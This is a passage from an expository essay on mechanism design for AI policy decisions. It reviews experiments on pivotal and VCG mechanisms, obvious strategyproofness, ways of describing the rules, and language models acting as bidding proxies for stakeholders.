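The same problem affects the paper's test of payoff tables. Eleven other students began with practice calculations, which didn't help. They then reported honestly 59% of the time when the project cost 22 and 52% when it cost 14. After they got payoff tables halfway through, the rate rose to 91% in both cases. But the first group had reached 82% and 88% in its second half without tables, though with costlier mistakes. With so few students, it is hard to tell how much the tables added.

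### Lies that cost nothing

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2003), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, tested whether weak incentives were to blame by comparing the pivotal mechanism with a VCG mechanism that has stronger incentives. In this second mechanism, two participants each report a favourite level of something, such as how cautious an assistant should be, and the mechanism adopts the average. Each participant's loss is the square of the distance between the adopted level and their true favourite. Each also pays an amount equal to the other's loss, calculated from the other's report.

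If a participant's true favourite is t, they report r and the other reports s, their payoff is

−[(r − t)² + (s − t)²] / 2.

The participant controls only the first term, so a report that is off by 2 costs 2 and one that is off by 4 costs 8, whatever the other participant does. But in the pivotal mechanism, the same lie might cost nothing in one round and a lot in the next.

In the experiment Saijo and Yamato describe, forty people used each mechanism, half in Tokyo in 1998 and half at Purdue University in 2003. They played eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each time. To avoid confusing participants with complicated rules, the experimenters showed them only payoff tables and didn't explain where the numbers came from. Both members of a pair chose an honest or equivalent report in 90 of 180 cases (50%) under the pivotal mechanism and in 146 (81%) under the other. Since both groups used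 payoff tables of similar size, difficulty with the rules can't explain the gap.

The authors had bad equilibria in mind as another explanation. Suppose the association and the clinic both report 0 because each expects the other to, while the poison centre reports −40. The decision is no, although direct answers would produce a net gain of 10. To change the decision alone, the association would have to pay 40 for something worth 30 to it, and the clinic would have to pay 40 for something worth 20. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, so the reports form a Nash equilibrium, but the decision is wrong.

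Mechanisms that avoid this problem achieve what the researchers call secure implementation, meaning that honesty is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium produces the intended outcome. A rule can be secure only if it is strategyproof and has a "rectangular" property. Suppose each of two participants would do equally well by telling the truth or a particular lie, given that the other is lying. The property requires that the two lies together produce the same outcome as if both told the truth. The pivotal mechanism doesn't have this property, as the example of the association and the clinic shows.

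Few mechanisms are secure. Saijo and Yamato report a proof that no efficient mechanism can be secure when there are finitely many options and participants may value them in any way. This rules out an efficient, secure mechanism even for a simple choice between direct answers and referral. Adopting the median favourite isn't secure either. If three stakeholders with favourites of 2, 3 and 9 all report 10, the median is 10 and none of them can change it alone, although they would all prefer 9.

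In the experiment, though, only one of the 180 pairs using the pivotal mechanism reached a bad equilibrium. The stronger mechanism probably did better because under it nearly every lie left the liar worse off. If so, a developer could expect more honest reports from asking stakeholders to set a level on a fine scale than from asking them to settle a yes-or-no question.

### Which mistakes do any damage?

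Judging a mechanism by how many reports are honest overstates how badly it performs, because many false reports don't change the decision. Under the pivotal mechanism, at least one member reported falsely in 90 pairs, but 60 of those pairs still reached the right decision. The project wrongly failed in the other 30, which is one sixth of all pairs.

Homma and colleagues found an even larger difference. They paired 40 students in Tokyo for 20 rounds, gave them payoff tables and paid them an average of about $33. The project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one member of each pair and 13 to the other. Both members chose an honest or equivalent report in 61% of cases, but at least 92% of cases ended with the right decision.

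Some of these lies made no difference to the student who told them but still reduced the partner's earnings. The student with a value of 9 earned the same by reporting 8 as by reporting 9, and most often reported 8. This raised the partner's pivotal charge from 1 to 2. The whole project was worth only 2 more than it cost, so the charge wiped out the entire gain.

Homma and colleagues compared the pivotal mechanism with a simpler arrangement in which each student offered a contribution. If the offers covered the cost, the project went ahead and each student paid their own offer. Otherwise, nobody paid. In 78% of cases, the students offered 8 and 12, which split the gain equally. The project went ahead in 79% of cases, less often than under the pivotal mechanism, but the students kept more of the gain because no money was wasted.

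This result isn't enough reason for a developer to just ask for contributions, because the students knew each other's values and could easily work out a fair split. Homma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with contributions in which groups made the right decision only about half the time. They also cite a 2006 study by Paul Healy that compared five mechanisms in groups of five people who didn't know each other's preferences. A VCG mechanism was the most efficient. Healy's groups chose a level on a continuous scale instead of voting a project up or down. This probably helped, because almost any misreport would then have changed the result.

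### Medical residencies and university places

Students who stand to lose a few dollars may not bother to look for the best strategy. Applicants for jobs and university places have more reason to try. Many systems for assigning these jobs and places use deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof for applicants. In laboratory versions, between 40% and 80% of participants report honestly, according to a Japanese overview of behavioural mechanism design (Kawagoe, 2022).

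Real applicants also misreport. Zhang cites Alex Rees-Jones (2018), who studied the American medical residency match, and Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer (2021), who studied admission to graduate programmes in psychology in Israel. The Israeli applicants could rank the same place with and without funding, and some ranked the unfunded version first. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó (2017) found similar mistakes in Hungarian university admissions.

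Researchers usually can't tell whether an applicant's list is honest, because they don't know what the applicant wants. Funding avoids this problem, since almost everyone would rather have the money. But it doesn't show why applicants made the mistake of misreporting that preference. Someone who expected to be refused funding might have left it off the list to avoid disappointment, as loss-aversion models predict.

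An applicant with no chance of getting funding loses nothing by turning it down. Laboratory participants make similarly harmless mistakes. In an experiment Kawagoe describes, people moved partners who ranked them highly to the top of their own lists, which often led to the same match as an honest list.

Such mistakes would matter more to an AI developer than to a university. A university only has to fill its places, so a false list that leads to the same admissions does no harm. But a developer might use the false reports to train later models or cite them as evidence of what the public wants.

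### Why do people misreport?

Confusion clearly plays a part. It is the natural explanation for why the students ignored the pivotal charge, and for why honest bidding rose from 20% to 47% when Masuda and colleagues advised bidders about the best strategy. Bidders also do better when the price rises on a clock. But confusion about the rules isn't enough to explain why half the pairs in Cason and colleagues' experiment failed to report honestly, since those participants never saw the rules.

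*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, the published version of Homma and colleagues' study, casts more doubt on the idea that payoff tables are what get people to report honestly. It adds a treatment in which 40 students learned the pivotal rules from numerical examples and then took a comprehension test. Of these, 27 mostly reported honestly, compared with 25 of the 40 who had used payoff tables. These students reported honestly far more often than Attiyeh and colleagues' groups, but each had only one partner and knew that partner's value. The careful instructions may also have helped.

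The published version also considers whether some students cared about their partners' earnings. If the student with a value of 9 reports 8 and the partner honestly reports 13, they end the round with 19 and 21. The partner can report 10 instead, which stops the project and leaves both with 20. Economists often model dislike of such inequality by subtracting β for each unit by which a person is ahead. The honest report is then worth 21 − 2β to the partner and the false one is worth 20, so a partner with a β above 1/2 prefers to lie. Three of the 20 students in this role regularly reported too little.

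Students can also be generous without lowering their own payoff. If the student with a value of 9 reports 10 instead of 8, their own payoff stays at 19, but the partner's rises from 21 to 23. Three of the 20 students in this role regularly overreported when they had learned the rules, and six did so when they had payoff tables. Two allied associations protect each other from pivotal charges in the same way, but these students did it without any agreement. Some bidders may instead act out of spite. Kawagoe mentions research suggesting that people who expect to lose a second-price auction bid high to make the winner pay more.

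We can learn very little about distrust from these experiments. The experimenters announced the rules, applied them immediately and had no stake in the result, so participants had no obvious reason to be suspicious. AI companies would face more doubt. A stakeholder might fear that the company would charge more than promised, use a high report against them in later negotiations, or ignore the reports. Participants misreported this much with little reason for distrust, so stakeholders would probably misreport more.

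Of these explanations, weak feedback seems the most important for the pivotal mechanism. It explains why people are honest more often when mistakes cost more, and why the mechanism that penalizes nearly every lie succeeds. It also makes the other problems worse, because confused people don't discover their error, and people with a slight preference for fairness, generosity or spite lose little or nothing by acting on it.

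### When a false report is an outright lie

Most of these experiments ask people to pick a number, and someone who picks the wrong number may not feel they are lying. But many people avoid clear lies, even profitable ones. In a standard test, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting certain results. A 2019 meta-analysis of 90 papers, with about 40,000 participants in 47 countries, found that people give up about three quarters of what they could gain by lying.

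In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested whether a mechanism could make use of this in an experiment with 159 people at Texas A&M University, who earned $13.61 on average for 40 minutes. In each round, two workers privately learned whether they were experts or beginners, and each sent a report. The reports determined their tasks and salaries. A third participant represented the employer and earned more if the reports were accurate.

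Honesty was a dominant strategy for every worker, but beginners had a second dominant strategy, which was to claim to be experts. They always earned the same either way. The lie could also earn the other worker up to $2 more, because two workers who claimed to be experts shared the difficult task and each got a high salary. A pair of workers therefore earned the most by always claiming to be experts, at the employer's expense. Brown and colleagues show that the employer can't fix this by redesigning the mechanism, since any mechanism that reliably achieves the employer's goal also has an equilibrium that the workers prefer.

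Changing the wording of the reports made beginners much more honest. When the reports had neutral names, "Option A" and "Option B", beginners chose the honest one only 20% of the time. When they had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", with the same incentives, they told the truth 65% of the time, so false reports fell by 45 percentage points. In another version with neutral names, the experimenters added a third option, which meant claiming to be an expert was no longer a dominant strategy. This reduced false reports by only 12 points, which might have been chance.

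*Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* found a similar effect when a false report required lying to another participant. Together, these results suggest that AI developers could discourage lying with a simple change, which is to ask stakeholders to confirm factual statements instead of choosing an option or moving a slider. For example, asking a hospital to state how many overdoses it treated last year should discourage lying more than asking it to rate its concern from 0 to 100.

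The effect may be weaker for preferences than for facts. A worker knows whether the screen says "beginner", but an association that values direct answers at 5 might tell itself that 100 reflects the importance of its cause. The beginners in the experiment also lost nothing themselves by being honest. People in the die-rolling studies did give up money to be honest, but the amounts were small and they were acting on their own behalf. Someone whose job is to represent patients might see exaggerating as ordinary advocacy.

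### Bidders who have to keep learning

In mechanisms where honesty isn't the best strategy, people have to learn how to bid, and conditions may change before they finish. *Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2026) studies this theoretically, using risk-neutral bidders with independent private values. First-price and second-price auctions should raise the same revenue from such bidders, but here the range of possible values shifts over time. The best bid in a second-price auction is still the bidder's value, but in a first-price auction it depends on the current range, so bidders have to adjust gradually and are always a little behind.

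The errors don't cancel out. Suppose Alice and Bob's values lie between 0 and 1 half the time and between 1 and 3 the other half, and the range changes too quickly for them to follow. Under the learning rule in the paper, bidders adjust faster when the range is narrow, because a small change in a bid has a larger effect on the chance of winning. They therefore learn more from the periods with low values and bid too little on average. The first-price auction raises about 0.92, compared with 1 for the second-price auction. If the ranges are 0 to 2 and 1 to 2 instead, the narrow range has the higher values, so they bid too much on average, and the first-price auction raises about 1.08, again compared with 1.

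Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for uniform distributions, bidders do better in first-price auctions when the lowest possible value and the width of the range rise and fall together, and worse when they move in opposite directions. Simulations with another type of distribution gave similar results, but the researchers haven't yet tested the prediction on real auction data.

This is a point in favour of strategyproof mechanisms for AI, where stakeholders' preferences may change with every model release. An honest report stays optimal when other people's preferences change, so a stakeholder who understands this once doesn't need to relearn it. However, the model assumes that everyone in the second-price auction bids honestly, and laboratory evidence shows that many people don't.

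### From students to organisations

Unlike students, companies and large associations can hire an economist, check a proof and run simulations before reporting. They also have far more at stake, and Soyama and Mori's small experiment suggests that costlier mistakes are less common. An advertiser that takes part in millions of auctions can compare strategies and correct even small errors. The laboratory rates of 10% or 20% are probably much too low for a well-staffed company in a frequently repeated mechanism.

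They may be about right for a patients' association that takes part once. Attiyeh and colleagues' groups were closer to this situation than any of the two-person experiments, because they had several members who didn't know each other's values. Later experiments got better results by removing these difficulties. Stakeholders in a real consultation would also have no practice rounds and might not learn for years whether a report had been a mistake. High stakes alone don't solve the problem, as the medical and university applicants show, and professional experience often fails to carry over to unfamiliar auctions.

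The size of false reports may also differ. The two-person experiments allowed at most a few dozen possible reports, and many false reports were close to the honest one, which is partly why they did so little damage. Without that limit, one confused or angry participant could report a million and decide the outcome, even if most participants were honest. That participant would, however, have to pay for the harm to everyone else.

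Expert advice can also work against the developer. A competent adviser would tell an association that it can't gain by misreporting alone, but would probably add that it could gain by coordinating with an ally. Organisations that already work together can act on that suggestion, while students in the laboratory rarely can.

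## Making honest reporting easier: simpler rules, clearer explanations and AI proxies

If people misreport because they can't find their best strategy, a designer can try to make that strategy easier to find, either by changing the procedure while keeping its outcomes the same or by changing only the explanation. Stakeholders might also hand the whole task to an AI system.

### Obviously strategyproof mechanisms

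In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard than strategyproofness. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof (OSP) if, at every point where a participant chooses, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of deviating there. "Worst" and "best" cover everything the other participants might do. Participants therefore need to compare only two results, rather than work through every combination of other people's reports.

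Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, illustrate the idea with a bidder who values an item at 4. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, an honest bid of 4 might win nothing, for a payoff of 0. A bid of 6 might win the item for free if everyone else bids 0, for a payoff of 4. A bid of 4 would also win for free in that case, but to notice this the bidder has to hold the others' bids fixed while comparing 4 with 6. Li's standard allows for people who don't do that, so the sealed-bid auction fails it.

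The ascending clock auction passes this test. When the price is 3, leaving gives the bidder 0. Staying in can't give less than 0, because the bidder can still leave at 4. Once the price reaches 4, leaving still gives 0, and staying in can't give more, because any win would cost at least 4.

This fits Li's finding that people play honestly much more often with the clock. Li's experiment also included a simpler task, which Zhang describes. Four people shared out four prizes in order of priority. In one version they all submitted ranked lists, and each person in turn received the highest prize on their list that was still available. In the other version they took turns picking a prize, which is OSP because people get whatever they pick. Picking in turn led to the result that honest play would produce in 93% of games, compared with 64% for lists. The most common mistake with lists was to put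 the two best prizes in the wrong order.

### How much of the gain comes from obviousness?

In Li's clock auction, unlike the sealed-bid auction, bidders watched a price rise, made their decisions as it rose, and saw when rivals dropped out. Of these features, only the live decisions are needed to make the auction OSP. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated the features experimentally by adding intermediate versions. In one version, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock rise, with each bidder dropping out automatically at their bid. The passive clock doesn't change the rules of the sealed-bid auction, so this version isn't OSP.

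The passive clock nevertheless removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the sealed-bid auction and the full clock auction. Live bidding removed another 12%, though that might have been chance. Letting bidders see their rivals drop out removed the rest, almost 40%, even though in theory that information is useless to people who know their own values.

These shares leave out the first three rounds. In the first round, most people bid too low in every version, and those with a live clock came closer to their values. Over time, people in the plain sealed-bid auction began to bid too high. Eventually about 40% of their bids were more than €1 above value, compared with less than 20% in every other version. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback rather than by looking for one, and that how they see the feedback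 matters a great deal.

This is encouraging for a developer who can give stakeholders practice. Without any change to the real rules, an association could try out reports against simulated opponents and watch the price of a yes climb until it passed the reported value. But a stakeholder who reports once, without practice, is like the first-round bidders, who did benefit from the live clock. That benefit may come partly from familiarity, because many people have seen an auction with a rising price. When the experimenters added an unfamiliar twist to all the auctions, live bidding no longer helped, even in the first round with the twist, although everyone had played ten ordinary auctions by then.

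### Comparing neighbouring reports

Zhang offers another explanation of why some mechanisms are easier than others. The bidder in the earlier example values an object at $3.50, bids in whole dollars and loses ties. Bids of $4 and $7 lead to different results in several cases, but neighbouring bids do so in only one. Bids of $4 and $5 differ only if the highest rival bid is exactly $4, and then the $5 bid wins at a loss. Bids of $3 and $4 differ only if the highest rival bid is exactly $3, and then the $4 bid wins at a profit. The bidder needs to know only their own value to tell which of two neighbouring bids is better. Someone who starts from any bid and keeps moving to a better neighbouring bid will arrive at $4.

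Zhang calls a mechanism local improvement solvable if this process always ends at a dominant strategy. The definition depends on which strategies count as neighbours. Neighbouring bids are one step apart, and neighbouring ranked lists differ by a swap of two adjacent entries.

A pick-a-number game shows how this differs from OSP. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each earns their own number plus 20 times the other player's. Adding one to your number always earns you one more, so picking 10 is always best. But picking 10 can earn you as little as 10, if the other player picks 0, while picking 9 can earn you as much as 209, if they pick 10. The game therefore isn't OSP, and Zhang proves that no strategyproof step-by-step version with the same outcomes can be OSP either.

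Chess has the opposite problem. If White has a winning strategy, it is obviously dominant by Li's definition, because the worst result of following it from any position it reaches is a win. But nobody knows what that strategy is. Comparing neighbouring plans doesn't reveal it, because a plan with two losing moves may be no better after White corrects only one of them. Similarly, fixing one of two wrong digits in a Sudoku grid still leaves the puzzle unsolved. OSP removes the need to reason about other people, but a problem can also be hard for other reasons.

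Zhang predicts that people will play honestly more often when the procedure draws their attention to neighbouring options. The passive clock fits this prediction, since it resolves a bid one price at a time, but Zhang acknowledges that learning from feedback would explain the result equally well. Other evidence is mixed. Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov had people pick prizes one at a time from a menu, knowing they could lose a prize and have to pick again. This raised honest play from 35% to 55% under one allocation rule, but only from 72% to 75% under another, an increase that might have been due to chance. The theory also doesn't explain why bidders in sealed-bid auctions tend to bid too high rather than too low.

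Splitting a decision into steps gives people more opportunities to make a mistake. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2026), whose experiment Zhang reviews, tested an OSP procedure for rationing. Participants chose at each step whether to stop or let their share move by one more unit. More of their individual choices were consistent with honest play than when they reported directly, but the final allocation was correct no more often. A version that gave people feedback before the real decision worked better, even though it wasn't OSP.

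### Why collective decisions are harder to simplify

The clock auction works because a bidder who leaves gets nothing and pays nothing, whatever happens next. Nobody can opt out of a decision about an AI system's behaviour in this way, because the policy applies to everyone.

The patients' association values direct answers about medication doses at 30. Under the pivotal mechanism, if the others are strongly opposed, an honest report might lead to a no and a payoff of 0. If the others are strongly in favour, a report of 15 might lead to a yes with nothing to pay and a payoff of 30. Honesty therefore isn't obviously best. Asking stakeholders one at a time doesn't help if the others' values could be large enough to settle the matter either way, because whoever chooses first knows nothing about the later reports and faces the same comparison.

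Bade and Gonczarowski use this kind of argument to show that median voting can't be OSP. Suppose three stakeholders are choosing a level of caution and one has to reveal something first. Honesty can, at worst, lead to the level that stakeholder likes least, if the other two both ask for it, while lying can, at best, lead to the stakeholder's favourite, if the other two both ask for that. The same problem arises with any sequence of questions, because someone has to answer first, and with more voters, because the others can still outvote that person.

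They also work out which rules do qualify when preferences are single-peaked and the outcome must be Pareto optimal, and call them "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". One stakeholder can choose freely from a central range but needs other stakeholders' approval to go beyond it, and the further out the choice, the more approvals it needs. For example, a clinic might be free to set caution anywhere from 4 to 6. It might need the poison centre's consent to go down to 3, and a regulator's as well to go down to 1. If two neighbouring levels remain, the rules can include a procedure for choosing between them.

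The only familiar rules in this class, apart from plain dictatorship, choose the lowest or the highest favourite. To find the lowest, the developer can start at 0 and raise the level until someone objects. A stakeholder whose favourite is 3 has no reason to object earlier, because they will get another chance at the next level. The result is 2 if the favourites are 2, 3 and 9, but it is 0 if even one stakeholder in a thousand wants 0.

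Payments don't solve this problem when there are several things to decide. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that an auction that sells more than one item, always maximises total value and never charges losers can't be OSP, even if bidders' values for the items simply add up. In their example, someone bids for a bottle of wine and then for a violin. While the price of the wine is still below its value to the bidder, leaving the wine auction might be followed by getting the violin for free, and staying might be followed by losing the violin to a rival. The choice about the wine doesn't affect who gets the violin, but a bidder who compares only the best case after leaving with the worst case after staying can't tell that staying is better. A developer who put several AI policies through such auctions in turn would have the same problem.

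For RLHF, this limits what a developer can expect from methods based on medians. With one feature and perfect data, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs would amount to median voting, and even then no rearrangement of the labeling task would make honesty obviously best. Labelers would also have trouble learning from experience, because each one answers many comparisons, the developer trains the model later, and nobody can see what different answers would have done. With real data, the method guarantees only that lying gains little, so it doesn't give labelers an exact dominant strategy to discover.

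Bade and Gonczarowski's results cover rules that don't use randomness. A developer could pick one labeler at random for each question and ask only that person. The labeler's answer would settle the question, so honesty would be obviously best, provided the labeler cared about each question separately. But this method, called random dictatorship, rules out compromises.

The median fails Li's test, but Zhang's kind of comparison works well for it. With three stakeholders, reports of 3 and 4 lead to different results only if one of the others asks for 3 or less and the other asks for 4 or more. In that case, the stakeholder gets whichever level they reported. Someone whose favourite is 3 can therefore see that each step toward 3 can only help. But it is hard to get people to think about the rule this way.

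### Explaining the rule differently

Most descriptions of a mechanism tell participants how to calculate the result for everyone. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions*, suggest instead telling each participant how their own result is determined. The other people's reports determine a menu of possible results, and the participant gets the one that their own report ranks highest. The participant can't change the menu, and an honest report gets them their favourite result on it, so the description comes close to proving that honesty is best.

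Median voting is usually described as sorting the three votes and adopting the middle one. In the menu description, each stakeholder is told that the available levels are the other two votes and everything between them, and that the developer will adopt the available level closest to their own vote. Suppose the stakeholders favour levels 2, 3 and 9 and vote accordingly. The stakeholder who favours 3 can get anything from 2 to 9, and so gets 3. The stakeholder who favours 9 can get only 2 or 3, and gets 3 by voting 9.

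Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tried both descriptions on groups of 100 people. Honest votes rose from 70% with the usual description to 80% with the menu. People who understood the description better voted honestly more often, but only with the menu. In a second-price auction with five bidders, however, the menu description made no difference. That is disappointing for the pivotal mechanism, because its menu has the same form, offering a no for free or a yes for 20.

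In a later experiment, *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) recruited 542 people, about half online and half at Cornell University. Each person ranked four prizes and competed for them with three computerised participants under deferred acceptance. The researchers gave different groups different explanations, then tested whether they understood that honest ranking was best.

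| Explanation | Average score on strategyproofness test | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Usual account of the procedure | 56% | 56% |
| Menu, with full details of how to calculate it | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of strategyproofness, in everyday language | 62% | 53% |
| Menu, without the calculation | 71% | 59% |

The usual explanation of the procedure taught people almost nothing about how to behave, although 76% of them could calculate a result without mistakes on their first attempt. The most successful explanation left out the calculation. People learned only that the other participants' rankings determine a set of prizes, and that you get the one you ranked highest.

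Even that explanation changed behaviour only modestly. The individual results suggest why. People who scored below about 75% on the test ranked honestly roughly half the time, and within that group higher scores came with hardly any increase in honesty. Above that level, most people ranked honestly 80% to 100% of the time. If understanding causes this jump, an explanation has to bring people past that level before it affects what they do. Some of the jump may instead reflect other traits of people who do well on such tests, although the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for demographics.

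A developer could skip the explanation and just advise stakeholders to be honest. Such advice more than doubled honest bidding in Masuda and colleagues' experiment. The organisation that runs the American medical residency match used to tell applicants to rank programmes in their true order of preference, and mentioned that research on its algorithm had led to a Nobel prize. Such advice depends on trust, and stakeholders may not trust a company that has an interest in what they report.

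The advice also has to be true. It would be only approximately true for the Pessimistic Median, and false for two allied associations under the pivotal mechanism. An association that discovered this might stop believing anything else the developer says. A menu description gives people a reason they can check for themselves, but it also requires trust, because they can't see how the developer arrived at their menu.

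### The cost of knowing what you want

All these experiments tell participants what each outcome is worth to them. A real association has to find out, perhaps by surveying patients or commissioning a study of overdoses. The computer scientists Kate Larson and Tuomas Sandholm studied auctions in which bidders have to spend resources to work out what an item is worth to them. They found that bidders can then have reason to act strategically even in a second-price auction, because what a bidder should investigate depends on what the rivals are likely to bid.

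Suppose the patients' association knows only that direct answers are worth either 10 or 50 to it, with equal probability, and that a study costing 4 would show which. The rural clinic reports 20 and the poison centre reports −40, so a yes would cost the association 20. Without the study, the association should report its average value of 30, which leads to a yes and an average gain of 10. With the study, it would pay for a yes only if the value turned out to be 50. Its average gain would then be 15, or 11 after paying for the study, so the study is worth doing.

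If a yes cost only 5, the association would want it in either case, and the study would waste 4. The association's best report, given what it knows, still doesn't depend on what the others report, but whether it should do the study does, so it has no dominant strategy for that decision. Skipping the study can also lead the pivotal mechanism to the wrong decision, even with honest reports. If the true value is 10 and the association honestly reports its average of 30, the decision is yes, although the true total is 10 + 20 − 40 = −10.

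Rising prices help here too. A bidder who knows that an item is worth at least 10 doesn't have to work out its exact value while the price is below 10. For a collective decision, a developer could run a preliminary round and tell stakeholders which questions look close, so that they investigate only those. But stakeholders might then misreport in the preliminary round to influence what others investigate.

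### Can language models find the best strategy?

An AI system can do the tedious work of reading a mechanism's rules, working through the cases and submitting a report. Researchers can fairly easily test whether it does so correctly. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had five language models bid in seven kinds of auction, giving them a value and telling them to maximise expected profit. They compared the bids with human results reconstructed from the averages in published experiments.

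In Li's sealed-bid second-price auctions, about half of people bid their value and about 40% bid more. Among the models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much, as people do. GPT-5-mini, the only one that reasons at length before answering, bid its value. Describing the sealed-bid auction as a clock auction improved the bids of GPT-4o and Claude, but not those of Gemini, which were already close to its values.

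Shah and colleagues studied whether models can stand in for people in experiments. GPT-5-mini played too well for that purpose, but a stakeholder would want a proxy that plays well. All five models in the study are now well behind the best available, so current systems are unlikely to have trouble finding the dominant strategy in a simple auction.

Still, results differ between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) ran a sealed-bid VCG auction 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only once, although its bids were usually close. The item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models, so the second model's errors never changed who won.

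In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) used language models as delegates in matching markets, such as the assignment of workers to jobs or children to nurseries. The models reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance. But how often the models were honest didn't closely match the incentives. Top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule, didn't always produce more honest reports than an adjusted form of deferred acceptance that isn't strategyproof.

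One possible explanation is that models often report honestly by default, not because they have worked out that honesty is in their interest. People also tend to be honest under the adjusted rule, so this wouldn't be unique to models. Default honesty would suit a developer who wants accurate reports, but a stakeholder might be less happy with a proxy that tells the truth when a lie would get a better result, and might instruct it to be more strategic.

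### Does VCG fail when values depend on the prompt?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that standard truthful auctions fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. How serious this problem is for AI proxies depends on whose valuations matter.

Suppose a proxy for the patients' association reports a value of 30 for direct answers when its prompt focuses on access to care, and 10 when a prompt with the same facts emphasises overdoses. If the model is bidding for itself and has no value apart from these reports, then "report your true value" has no definite meaning. The VCG proof assumes that a fixed value exists and shows that reporting it is best, so the proof is still valid but doesn't apply here. Changing the payments wouldn't help, because there would still be no true value for the model to report.

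If the model represents the association, the relevant value is the association's. Suppose that value is 30 and a yes costs 20. Under the payments, 30 is still a best report. If the proxy reports 10, the association misses a gain of 10 because of the proxy's error. The report depends on wording here because the proxy mismeasures a real value, so the developer should fix the measurement and can leave the payments alone.

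The wording of a survey affects people's answers too, but someone else may control the wording a proxy is given. A developer that supplies both the mechanism and the proxy could push reports up or down by rewriting the background information, without changing any rule. The association could check for this by asking its proxy the same question in several ways before letting it report.

Guo pairs the negative result with one on the feasibility of OSP mechanisms for language-model agents. Simpler rules could help a model that has trouble finding its best strategy. But they wouldn't give it a stable value, and a clock auction might make the problem worse because wording could affect the model's response at every price.

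### What a proxy has to learn from its principal

In the auction tests, the researchers wrote each model's value into its prompt. A real proxy has to learn that value from its principal, the person or organisation it represents. It would need to know how much the principal would pay for one policy over another, how new evidence would change that amount, how much the principal can afford and how the principal feels about risk. If the principal is an organisation, the proxy would also need to know whose wishes count when the leadership and the members disagree. Hoshino and colleagues treat faithfulness to the individual's preferences as a precondition for delegating important decisions.

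Small errors in the proxy's estimate of the value need not reduce the principal's gain much. Suppose the association's value is 30 and the price of a yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60. An accurate proxy gains the association 7.5 on average. If the proxy estimates the value at 36, it makes a bad purchase only when the price falls between 30 and 36, which reduces the average gain by 0.3. If it estimates the value at 45, the average loss is 1.9, a quarter of the accurate proxy's gain. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a few good questions may eliminate most of it.

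Errors that many proxies share are more dangerous for the decision itself. A poison centre can give its proxy figures on past overdoses, while patients may struggle to put a number on the convenience of a quick answer. If the proxies for the association and the clinic both understate their principals' values by 25%, the total becomes 22.5 + 15 − 40 = −2.5, and the decision changes from yes to no even though no stakeholder has lied and no proxy has made a strategic mistake.

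The principal must also want to tell the proxy the truth. If the proxy only passes the principal's value to a strategyproof mechanism, a principal acting alone has no reason to mislead the proxy. It can have a reason when proxies adjust their behaviour to one another, as did the advertiser that won more queries by understating its budget to its own auto-bidder.

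## Why a repair for one problem can fail under another

Most repairs so far come with a proof that drops one standard assumption and keeps the rest. Dughmi and Peres's insurance protects stakeholders who dislike risk but can pay any charge. The random charges of Bhattacharya and colleagues suit stakeholders who have little money but don't mind risk. A patients' association may well dislike risk and also have a small budget, in which case neither proof applies.

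### Risk aversion with a budget

The earlier stakeholder values its preferred reply at 0.8 and gets it with a probability equal to its report. Under the original rule, it pays 0.32 if it reports honestly, whichever reply the model gives, which is within a budget of 0.40. It may still misreport because it dislikes the risk of paying without getting the reply it prefers.

The insurance removes that risk by charging 0.48 after the preferred reply and paying out 0.32 after the other one. But the stakeholder doesn't have 0.48, so it can't report honestly. The highest report it can afford is about 0.55, for which it pays 0.40 after the preferred reply or receives 0.15 after the other one. This is its best report however risk averse it is, and it lowers the chance of the preferred reply from 80% to 55%.

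The developer can stay within the budget by charging 0.40 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, which keeps the average charge at 0.32. But if the charge and the reply are drawn independently, an honest stakeholder has a 16% chance of paying 0.40 and getting the wrong reply, which is the kind of risk the insurance removed. The developer could instead charge the 0.40 only after the preferred reply. That happens to work for this stakeholder, but one with 0.50 to spend and square-root utility would report 1.

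The developer could resolve the conflict between the insurance and the budget by paying a subsidy. If every participant received 0.08 regardless of its report, the stakeholder would pay 0.40 after the preferred reply and receive 0.40 after the other, so it could afford to be honest. Since no insured charge exceeds 0.50, a subsidy of 0.50 would let even a stakeholder with no money report honestly. But the developer would have to pay the subsidy to everyone, including people who don't care about the reply and anyone with several accounts.

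Another conflict between the two repairs is harder to resolve. Drawing a price at random protects risk-averse stakeholders because it amounts to a lottery over strategyproof rules. But when bidders have private budgets and the auctioneer sells several identical units, Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan proved that no deterministic strategyproof auction is Pareto optimal, provided honest bidders never end up worse off and the auctioneer never pays bidders. A lottery over such auctions doesn't help, because each of them would have to be Pareto optimal, which the theorem rules out. The auction by Bhattacharya and colleagues avoids the theorem only because honesty in it is best on average, which isn't enough to protect risk-averse bidders.

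### Auctions that allow for both

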